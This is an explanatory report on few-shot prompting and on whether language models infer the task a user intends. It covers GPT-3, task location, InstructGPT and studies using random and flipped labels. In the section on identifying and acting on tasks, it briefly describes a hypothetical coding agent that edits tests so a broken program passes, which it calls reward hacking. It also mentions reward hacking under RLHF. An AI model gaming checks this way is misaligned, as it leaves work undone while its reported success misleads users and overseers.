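# Few-shot prompting and whether language models infer what users want

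## Requests, examples and what counts as understanding them

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to do a task by showing it a few worked examples. Someone who wants capital cities can type three countries with their capitals, add a fourth country, and leave the model to supply the missing name. The prompt need not include the word "capital". Ordinary requests also leave things unsaid. A person who asks for a shorter version of a letter rarely says which parts must stay. A person's *intent* is what they want done, including what they leave unsaid. Researchers have tested whether models work out this intent and whether they then act on it.

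### How a language model continues text

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, show the idea with the words "so long and thanks for". In their illustration the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the word after it. Once "all" is in place, the probability of "the" is 0.77. The program repeats the step until it has written a whole answer. In symbols, each step computes P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of word number i given all the words before it. (Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.)

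Many tasks fit this form. If the text so far is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is a probable word after it, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. To classify the remark "I like Jackie Chan" as positive or negative, one can give the model an unfinished sentence about the remark's sentiment and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

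A *prompt* is the text a model receives before it writes. It often includes more than the user typed, because the company behind a chatbot usually puts its own text, the system prompt, before the user's words. A system prompt might tell the model to answer briefly. The same question typed into two different products may therefore be part of two different prompts.

### Demonstrations and instructions

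A *demonstration* is a worked example in the prompt, an input paired with the output wanted for it. This prompt has three demonstrations and an unfinished fourth line:

```
France: Paris
Japan: Tokyo
Kenya: Nairobi
Peru:
```

Here is the same task as an instruction:

```
Name the capital of Peru.
```

The answer to both prompts is Lima. The list is a *few-shot* prompt, and the instruction is a *zero-shot* prompt because it has no demonstrations. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3 brought few-shot prompting into wide use.

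The instruction states how the answer relates to Peru but not what format it should take, so "Lima", a full sentence or a paragraph about the city would all comply. The list shows the format, but the model has to work out the relation from the examples. Many real prompts combine the two by putting a line of instruction above the examples.

*In-context learning* is a change in what a model does caused by its prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it differs from training because it does not change the model's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Only the prompt and the model's internal computation change, so the effect ends when the examples are removed from the prompt.

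### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A *base model* has had only the first stage of training, which is next-word prediction on a very large body of text. Given a request, it writes what might come next in a document, which is not always a response that carries out the request. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote in English that the small dog crossed the road. Both are plausible continuations, because requests can appear in lists of similar requests, and a phrase about a small dog is often followed by something the dog did.

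An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to carry out requests. They continue training it to predict the next word, now on a collection of instructions with suitable responses. One such collection, Flan 2022, has 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks. The aim is a model that follows instructions in general, including kinds that aren't in the collection. Usually, people then compare different responses to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the language model again.

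An instruction-tuned model still writes one word at a time, but training has changed which words are probable, even when the user hasn't asked for anything. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example in which the prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The instruction-tuned model Tülu 3 writes a complete sentence naming George W. Bush instead of finishing the user's, then adds the dates of his two terms, much as it would if the user had asked a question.

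For a base model, the list of countries probably works more reliably than the other prompt above, because a city is by far the most likely continuation. The same model might follow "Name the capital of Peru" with "Name the capital of Chile", as in a quiz. An instruction-tuned model should answer either prompt correctly. If a base model fails, it may therefore be only because the prompt did not look like the start of a document containing the answer.

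### Why examples never fully fix a task

The three demonstrations fit the rule "give the country's capital". They fit "give the country's largest city" just as well.

| Country | Capital | Largest city |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris |
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Nairobi |
| Peru | Lima | Lima |
| Canada | Ottawa | Toronto |

Lima is both the capital and the largest city of Peru, so a model that answers "Lima" could be following a rule to name either one. Asking about Canada would show which, because its capital is Ottawa and its largest city is Toronto. Adding more examples to the prompt helps only if they also distinguish the two rules. "Egypt: Cairo" and "Chile: Santiago" fit both, while "Canada: Ottawa" rules out the largest city.

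Other rules fit even that line. "Give the city where the government sits" fits all the examples so far and differs from "give the capital" only for countries such as the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam but whose government sits in The Hague. One can also construct a rule that agrees with every demonstration by changing the intended rule's answer for one country that the list does not mention, such as making the answer for Brazil São Paulo. This is possible for any finite list that leaves some inputs out, so no number of examples narrows the possibilities to one while there are more inputs to come.

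People seldom notice the problem because they never consider the rule about Brazil. The examples are consistent with that rule, but people overlook it because they already expect that tasks are usually simple and that someone listing countries and cities probably has capitals in mind. A model that interprets the list as a person would must also treat some tasks as more likely than others before it sees any examples.

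In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) define *task ambiguity* as more than one task being consistent with the instructions or examples provided. They distinguish it from ambiguity in the input. For example, asking whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" is a clear task, but the sentence lacks the information needed to answer. Task ambiguity also affects ordinary training, where it can go unnoticed for a long time. If every training photograph of a certain object happens to have a watermark, a system can score well by detecting the watermark, and the error appears only on photographs without one.

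Written instructions have the same weakness. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) lists incomplete or poorly chosen task descriptions among the sources of ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues doubt that even a careful description can cover everything that matters in a complex job such as programming. For example, "Make this program faster" does not specify whether the program may use more memory or whether its output may change in the last decimal place, and the person asking may not have thought about either.

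### "Do what I mean"

Programmers were trying to make computers act on intent long before language models existed. The phrase "do what I mean" comes from Warren Teitelman, who wrote an error-correcting package of that name (DWIM) for BBN Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp developed at Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Steele and Gabriel, in *Evolution of Lisp*, trace the ideas behind it to Teitelman's 1966 doctoral thesis. Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates the package to 1968, but Teitelman's 2008 retrospective, *History of Interlisp*, dates its introduction to 1970.

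Teitelman recalled working one night at a teletype whose keys stuck and doubled letters. Any competent Lisp programmer watching would have known what he was trying to type, even without knowing what the program was for. He saw no reason why the computer could not recognise it too.

*Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) describes how the DWIM package worked. If a user types DEFIN instead of DEFINE, Lisp would normally stop with an error because it has no function called DEFIN. DWIM instead compares the unknown word with a list of names that would make sense at that point, finds that DEFINE is very close, prints "=DEFINE" to tell the user, and carries out the corrected command. If the mistake is inside a program the user has written, DWIM prints the proposed change and waits for approval, but goes ahead if the user does not respond within a set time.

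A wrong guess usually caused little trouble. The user could reverse any correction with the command UNDO and, as the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual points out, would have had to step in anyway because an error had already occurred. The manual allows for one exception, a mistaken correction that starts a destructive operation before the user can interrupt it. Critics complained that the package suited only Teitelman's own typing mistakes.

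The package was used mainly when Lisp encountered a name it did not recognise. Teitelman's 1972 paper also describes a user who deletes some information from every item in a list called ELTS and then realises that he meant the list ELEMENTS. The command was valid and ran without an error, so a spelling corrector had nothing to correct, and the remedy was UNDO. Requests to language models tend to go wrong in this second way. They make sense as written, so no error message shows where the wording differs from what the user meant.

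In Interlisp, the successor to BBN Lisp, the idea grew beyond typing errors. In *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant*, Teitelman (1977) called "Do What I Mean" a design philosophy that he and his colleagues had tried to follow throughout the system. In his example, a user points roughly to where a menu should appear, and the system shifts the menu so that it does not cover other windows. The user has made no mistake but has left the exact position unspecified. "Do what I mean" now means following the intent of an input when its literal content is wrong or incomplete.

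### Identifying, stating and acting on a task

When DWIM corrected DEFIN, the spelling corrector printed the same word that it chose, and Lisp ran that word. Nothing guarantees that a language model's choice of task, its description of the task and its output will agree in this way, so we name the three abilities separately. *Identifying* a task means picking out the intended task from those that fit the prompt, *stating* it means putting it into words, and *acting* on it means producing what it calls for. We use "infer" and "understand" to cover all three. These words refer here to measurable behaviour and to signals inside a model, and do not imply that the model is conscious.

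An answer is evidence that a model has identified a task only if the other candidate tasks would give a different answer. After the original three demonstrations, answering "Ottawa" for Canada suggests that the model is naming the capital rather than the largest city. Answering "Lima" for Peru doesn't distinguish the two tasks, because Lima is both. Researchers can also examine the model's *hidden state*, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt, by training a small separate program to identify from those numbers which task the demonstrations came from. If the program succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it when it writes.

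The obvious way to test whether a model can state the rule is to ask for it and compare the answer with the intended rule. The comparison has to be fairly strict. "Each answer is a city in that country" is true of every demonstration, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between Ottawa and Toronto for Canada. Whether the model can act on the rule is the most direct to measure, by giving it new inputs and checking its outputs or, if it is an agent that edits files, the contents of the files when it has finished.

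A model's ability to continue a pattern is weak evidence that it can describe the pattern, and vice versa. Native English speakers say "a big red barn" rather than "a red big barn", but most could not state the rule for adjective order. A model may likewise continue a pattern correctly but describe it badly. It may also describe the pattern well but fail to continue it because it lacks the knowledge. For example, it may correctly state that the task is to give each country's capital without knowing the capital of Burkina Faso. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the model misidentified the task.

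A correct statement of the rule also doesn't prove that the model used it to produce its earlier answers. Asking for the rule changes the prompt, and the model may work out the rule only then, from the examples and those answers.

A model that can state a request may also fail to carry it out for a less innocent reason than missing knowledge. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to repair a program when the agent's score depends on whether a set of tests passes. The agent might describe the repair accurately and then edit the tests so that the broken program passes them. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that the person who set the task did not want. The accurate description shows that the agent could put the request into words, even though it left the program broken.

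## GPT-3: do examples teach a task or point to it?

In 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well a model could do a task after reading only a few examples in its prompt. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, was a base model with 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. It did well on many tasks, but the results didn't show whether GPT-3 learned each task from the examples in the prompt, or could already do the task and needed the examples only to tell which one the user wanted.

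### Zero, one and a few examples

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. A one-shot prompt had an instruction and a single demonstration. A few-shot prompt had as many demonstrations as would fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could read at once, usually 10 to 100.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" includes a one-shot condition because people often receive tasks with a single example, for instance on websites that pay workers for small jobs. It describes the zero-shot condition, which gives no examples, as possibly unfair even to a person. Someone told to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what the table should include or how to lay it out.

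| Test (% correct) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

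The TriviaQA demonstrations were other questions with their answers, so they could hardly have supplied the facts GPT-3 needed. If GPT-3 answered more questions correctly with demonstrations in the prompt, it must have already stored some of those answers but failed to produce them from the instruction alone. The same reasoning applies to WebQuestions, where the score nearly tripled. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data.

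LAMBADA shows one way in which a model can miss the point of a test. The right answer is always the single word that ends a passage, but a model that simply continues the text has no way of knowing this, and gives some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote demonstrations with a blank at the end, each followed by one word. With enough of these, accuracy rose to 86.4%. One demonstration did worse than none, perhaps, they suggest, because the models needed several to recognise the pattern. (The zero-shot prompt had no blank, so the number of examples was not the only difference.)

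Larger models also generally gained more from examples. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Across 42 tests, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. On LAMBADA, the same fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by about 10%.

### Learning a task or recognising it

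Despite its title, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch as it reads the prompt or recognises a pattern it met in training. Brown and colleagues raise the question in a footnote and later describe a range of possibilities, from recognising a task seen in much the same form during training to learning an entirely new skill from the prompt. They expect the answer to vary by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, for example, because its prompts were too short to teach it a language.

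Brown and colleagues' best evidence for learning comes from the scrambled-word tasks. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word such as "succession" from a string with a punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters. It succeeded 8.3% of the time when given only an instruction and 67.2% of the time when given examples. Such strings are unlikely to be common in training text, though Brown and colleagues could not rule them out. They concluded that the model did appear to learn these tasks from the prompt.

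A rise of this kind doesn't establish that the examples taught GPT-3 the task. The WebQuestions score also started low and climbed steeply, though the examples there cannot have taught GPT-3 the answers. GPT-3 may have seen enough garbled text in training to know how to clean it up, and needed the examples only to identify the task. The rule for restoring backwards words is easy to state, yet a hundred demonstrations left the score below 1%. Because GPT-3 reads tokens rather than letters, it has to work out the spelling inside each token before it can reverse anything. It may have identified the task but been unable to do it, and we can't tell from the score which step failed.

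Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on correcting English, using pairs labelled "Poor English input" and "Good English output". Given a clumsy sentence about Mary arranging for John to rent a house cheap in St. Louis, the model fixed the word order but dropped the word "cheap", which changed the meaning. Someone who asks for better grammar usually wants the meaning preserved, but the labels did not make that explicit.

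### A colon in place of examples

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that examples mostly point GPT-3 to a task rather than teach it one. In their view, GPT-3 learns to do many tasks during training, and the examples help it identify which one to do. They called this *task location*.

They tested the idea on French-to-English translation. A few pairs of sentences cannot teach a model French, so if examples raise its score, they probably do it by making the task clear. If so, a prompt that makes the task equally clear without examples should work as well.

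The score they used, BLEU, measures how closely a machine's translation matches one made by a person. It counts how many of the machine's single words also occur in the human version, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. With p₁ to p₄ as those four shares, and a penalty that applies only when the output is too short,

BLEU = 100 × penalty × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the human version is "the small boat crossed the lake" and the machine writes "the little boat crossed the lake". Five of the machine's six words match, as do three of its five pairs of consecutive words, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. The score is about 54 out of 100, though most readers would accept the translation. An output that stays in French scores close to zero. In practice, researchers count matches over a whole test set because scores for single sentences are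 erratic.

Reynolds and McDonell's "simple colon" prompt contains the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate:

```
French: Le train est en retard.
English:
```

They also wrote a "master translator" prompt, which introduces the French phrase and then says that a masterful translator flawlessly translates it into English. They tested both prompts on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers, and compared them with prompts in the format of OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the two models, so they inferred that Babbage and Curie matched the paper's models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights.

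| Prompt (BLEU score) | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

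On Curie, the colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score only to 33.4, so the examples added almost nothing once the prompt had made the task clear.

Zero-shot scores in OpenAI's format were low because the model often didn't try to translate. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that in many of the failures it wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. An instruction such as "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence leaves this possible, because a passage of French often runs to more than one sentence. The colon prompt makes it much less likely, since text after the label "English:" is nearly always English. To reduce task ambiguity, they recommended writing prompts that fit the wanted continuation and rule out unwanted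 ones.

The same reasoning helps explain why one example lowered the colon prompt's score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model treated the example's content as relevant to the new sentence, as though both belonged to one story. If the example mentioned a late train, the train might turn up in the next translation. Ten unrelated examples look much more like a list of separate translations, and on Curie the score recovered. In OpenAI's format one example helped, probably because the zero-shot version conveyed the task so badly that any example was an improvement.

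### How far the figures support task location

On Babbage, the colon prompt scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. The master translator prompt scored higher than both, at 26.5, but its margin over the ten examples is small, and Reynolds and McDonell had tried more than one wording. The smaller model may have needed a more explicit prompt.

OpenAI's published score for 64 examples is a bigger difficulty. The model thought to be Curie scored 38.3, five points higher than with the colon prompt. Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test because of limits on the service. When they reran the one-example test, they got 24.1 where OpenAI had reported 31.4, so something besides the prompt differed between the two sets of tests. An equal drop would put the 64-example score near 31, below the colon prompt, but we can't tell from these figures whether a rerun would have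 produced one.

Even in OpenAI's own results, the score rose by about seven points between one example and 64. Task location can explain this if the model still leaves many sentences untranslated after one example but very few after 64. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that the zero-shot and 64-example scores would be close without the cases where the model never attempted a translation, but they did not test this. The extra examples might also have shown the model the style of the human translations, and matching that style raises the BLEU score.

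They tested only one language pair, for reasons of time and budget, and Brown and colleagues already believed GPT-3 had learned to translate in training. Their results are good evidence that examples in translation mostly point the model to a task it already knows, at least on Curie, but they don't show whether the same is true of unscrambling words. Later researchers ran a more direct test by keeping the examples and making their answers wrong.

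### Training a model to follow requests

If GPT-3 often failed because it did not recognise a request as something to carry out, developers could try to fix that in training so that users would not have to search for a good prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the result InstructGPT. They presented it as work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. GPT-3 had already caused a dispute about alignment in 2020.

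They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages. First the contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs a separate reward model learned to give each response a score, r, by minimising

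loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the winner. If the model scores the winner two points higher, the estimate is 88% and the loss is small, but if it scores the loser two points higher, the estimate drops to 12% and the loss is large. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes the two scores towards the order people prefer.

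The last stage trained the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving its probabilities far from those of the first-stage model. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards answers that the reward model scored highly but people would not have liked, which is a form of reward hacking.

A user who wanted a story about a frog might ask for one, supply two frog stories as examples, or type the opening of a story and stop. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The contractors had not written most of these prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their reading could differ from what the user meant. InstructGPT therefore learned from the contractors' guesses about what other people wanted. The contractors agreed with each other about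 73% of the time.

In direct comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, give or take three points. Adding a few-shot prompt to GPT-3 lowered that figure to 71%, give or take four, so GPT-3's share of wins rose from 15% to 29%. The prompt was a fixed opening, placed before every request to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and did not contain examples of the user's own task. Two of the researchers had competed to write it, with an hour each, and the reward model's scores decided the winner. A better prompt might have raised GPT-3's share further, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT by a wide margin.

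This training mattered more than size. The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. Most of the test prompts came from customers using early InstructGPT models and may have favored InstructGPT, so Ouyang and colleagues also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change much.

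A preference doesn't show that the preferred model identified the task better, because raters also reward accuracy and a suitable tone. But the contractors also judged that InstructGPT less often missed the instruction entirely and more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its new training data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. That fits task location well, since the extra training seems to have made existing abilities easier to use. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question.

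### What examples still do

Most current models have had this kind of training, and many are also trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Examples now help these models much less with mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned open models on school-level word problems (the GSM8K test set) and harder competition problems. The stronger models usually did at least as well with only an instruction to reason step by step as they did with the same instruction and eight solved problems.

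Part of the apparent benefit of examples came from a scoring error. The instruction was to put the final answer in a box, but common scoring programs took the last number in the response, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. Examples led the models to finish in the format the program required, which raised their scores. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, the zero-shot scores overtook the few-shot ones. They also found that, under the old scoring, examples helped even when the questions and solutions were replaced with "xxx", leaving only the closing phrase that introduces the answer.

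Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, scored answers to GSM8K in two ways. One program looked for the answer after four hash signs, the format of the solved problems in the data set. The other method asked the model to state its final number. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, the results were:

| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
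|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| % correct, looking for the hash signs | 3.0 | 14.7 | 52.8 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| % correct, asking for the final number | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 84.5 |

The second row shows that the model could already solve the problems and that the examples taught it where to put the answer, although the first row looks like a model learning arithmetic from examples. With no examples it scored 88.6%. Mathstral, a model built for mathematics, scored 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.2% with solved problems from the data set. This drop in accuracy nearly disappeared when the examples were solutions that Mathstral had written itself. Pushkin and colleagues think that models lose accuracy when they have to imitate someone else's way of setting out a solution.

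Weaker models still benefit from examples. Cheng and colleagues found clear gains for LLaMA2-7B, an older model, and LLaMA3.2-1B, a very small one. They attribute the gains to the solution steps in the examples, which these models struggle to produce on their own. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.3% when given only the problem and about 80% with examples. But it scored 81.4% with the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no examples, much as a colon had replaced ten example translations in prompts for Curie.

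Other reasoning tests from 2026 had similar results. In *TEMPER* (2026), instruction-tuned open models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with worked examples and 80.9% without them. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets puzzles in worlds with altered rules, examples lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules.

Flawed examples can lower a model's scores. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, used three examples per task. Scores fell on mathematics and science, where the examples gave answers without any working. This is probably because the models copied that format, which nobody had meant as part of the task, and skipped the reasoning they would otherwise have written out. The same number of examples helped most models on question answering and summaries, where the length and format of a good answer are harder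 to guess.

Examples also help models sort text into categories. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples improved the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by about 1 to 3% on most tasks, and by 3.9% on detecting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, although its score fell by 4.3% on one task. Sarcasm is a matter of judgment, and a few labelled examples may show what the test's makers counted as sarcastic better than a definition could. Base models still rely on examples the most. On the image-and-text tasks of *FewMMBench* (2026), some base models gained more than ten points, while instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing.

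Developers' advice has shifted in the same direction. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Multishot prompting* called examples a "secret weapon" and said that more of them meant better performance. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now recommends them mainly for steering format, tone and structure, and suggests three to five. In early 2025 OpenAI told users of its reasoning models to try a prompt without examples first, and to add some only if the output had complex requirements. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this advice with surprise, because giving examples was still the most powerful prompting tip he knew. For programs that need output in a fixed format, OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 recommends a separate setting that enforces the format, replacing one use of examples.

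OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* also advises showing a diverse range of inputs, and Anthropic explains that a model may otherwise pick up a pattern the user did not intend. For example, if every sample review labelled "Negative" mentions a late delivery, the model could label other reviews negative because they mention lateness. For reasoning models, OpenAI says examples should match the written instructions closely, since mismatches may worsen the results.

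## Examples with wrong answers

If demonstrations mostly point a model to a task it already knows, wrong answers in them might do little harm. A list of film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" shows that the task is to judge reviews, even if the labels are mixed up. But if a model learns the task from how the reviews and labels are paired, mixing up the labels should make its answers much less accurate.

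### Labels drawn at random

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared prompts with no demonstrations, prompts with 16 correct ones, and prompts that paired the same kind of inputs with labels drawn at random from the task's own list. Here is a short prompt with random labels, using invented sentences, for a task that sorts financial news into positive, neutral and negative:

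```
Quarterly profit rose by a third.
neutral

The company has not yet named a new chairman.
neutral

The mill will close in May with the loss of 90 jobs.
positive

Orders doubled over the summer.
```

The first and third labels are wrong, and the second is right by chance. About a third of randomly chosen labels are correct when there are three possible labels, and about half are when there are two.

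Min and colleagues counted 12 models, which were six language models used in two ways each. The smallest had 774 million weights and the largest was GPT-3. The *direct* method picks the label that is most probable after the new text, and the *channel* method picks the label after which the new text is most probable. With demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) and a new text x, the two methods choose the label y that maximises

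direct: P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

channel: P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)

Min and colleagues tested models on 26 data sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The models usually scored clearly higher with correct demonstrations than with none. When the correct labels were replaced with random ones, nearly all models lost no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In a smaller test, the researchers made every label wrong. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

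They then changed other parts of the demonstrations to find out what the models were using.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the right list | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
| Unrelated text in place of the inputs, with random labels | A further 3 to 16 points lower in most settings |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the right list (direct method); little change (channel method) |
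| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format, a text followed by a label. They wrote that if learning a task means learning how inputs relate to labels, their results suggest that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. They saw this as support for task location, although they still thought demonstrations were the least ambiguous way to convey a task. They also expected random labels to work only where training had already taught the model how inputs relate to labels.

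### What the average leaves out

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that an average over many data sets hides large differences. On one set of posts labelled for hate speech, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels was about 80 points higher than with entirely wrong ones. To measure the effect on each data set, they varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line:

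accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct)

The slope β₁ is how many points of accuracy a model loses for each percentage point of labels made wrong. Across 17 classification data sets, in the paper's own set-up, the average slope was as high as 0.309. At that rate, changing all the labels from correct to wrong lowers accuracy by about 31 points. The slope on individual data sets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value for hate speech.

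Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method and a longer task description in the prompt each make a model less sensitive to wrong labels. The choice of tasks also matters. On tasks where the slope was below 0.1, the model usually did little better than guessing even with correct labels. Wrong labels could not lower accuracy much on these tasks, so including them in the results makes wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

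The hate-speech result is harder to interpret because some of these data sets contain far more of one label than another. Replacing labels with wrong ones therefore also changes how often each appears, and a model may respond to that. When Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label on the unbalanced data sets, the effect shrank, but the average slope was still 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for GPT-J. Min and colleagues also reported a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for GPT-J on financial news. Both groups therefore agree that the damage depends on the task, but they disagree about which tasks are typical.

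### Why flipped labels are a different test

Random labels cannot show whether a model is able to learn from the pairs, because random pairs contain no rule to learn. Flipped labels do contain one. If every favourable review carries the label "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", the pairs are consistent with each other but contradict the usual meaning of the words. Two imaginary models show the difference on a task with two labels, scored by their usual meaning:

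| | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only what the labels mean | High | High | High |
| Uses only the pairs in the prompt | High | About 50% | Near 0% |

A high score with random labels therefore suggests that a model is relying on what it learned in training, but doesn't show that it would ignore a consistent rule if the prompt had one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) draws the same distinction: researchers still expect the usual answer after random labels, but use flipped labels to test whether the model has inferred the new relation.

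Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations of each class. With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped label more than three quarters of the time. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about chance, which helps explain why Min and colleagues found that the models of 2022 relied so little on the pairs.

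Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could not rely on the labels' meanings. Accuracy fell a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. Large models could evidently use the example pairs when they had to, and text-davinci-002 used them even when the labels' usual meanings contradicted them.

Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was more accurate than the base model when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But its accuracy with flipped labels never fell below chance, so it was more likely than the base model to keep using the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative". This is not true of all instruction-tuned models, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and its accuracy did fall below chance.

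It isn't obvious whether a user would want a model to follow wrong labels or ignore them. Someone who consistently labels good reviews "negative" may be using a private code, or may have sorted one column of a spreadsheet and not the other. A written instruction can make an error the more likely explanation. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) put an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review above the examples and then flipped their labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of a set of film reviews correctly with eight correct examples, and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. With the flipped examples, it followed the instruction and the labels about half the time each, which would serve neither a user with a private code nor one who had made a mistake.

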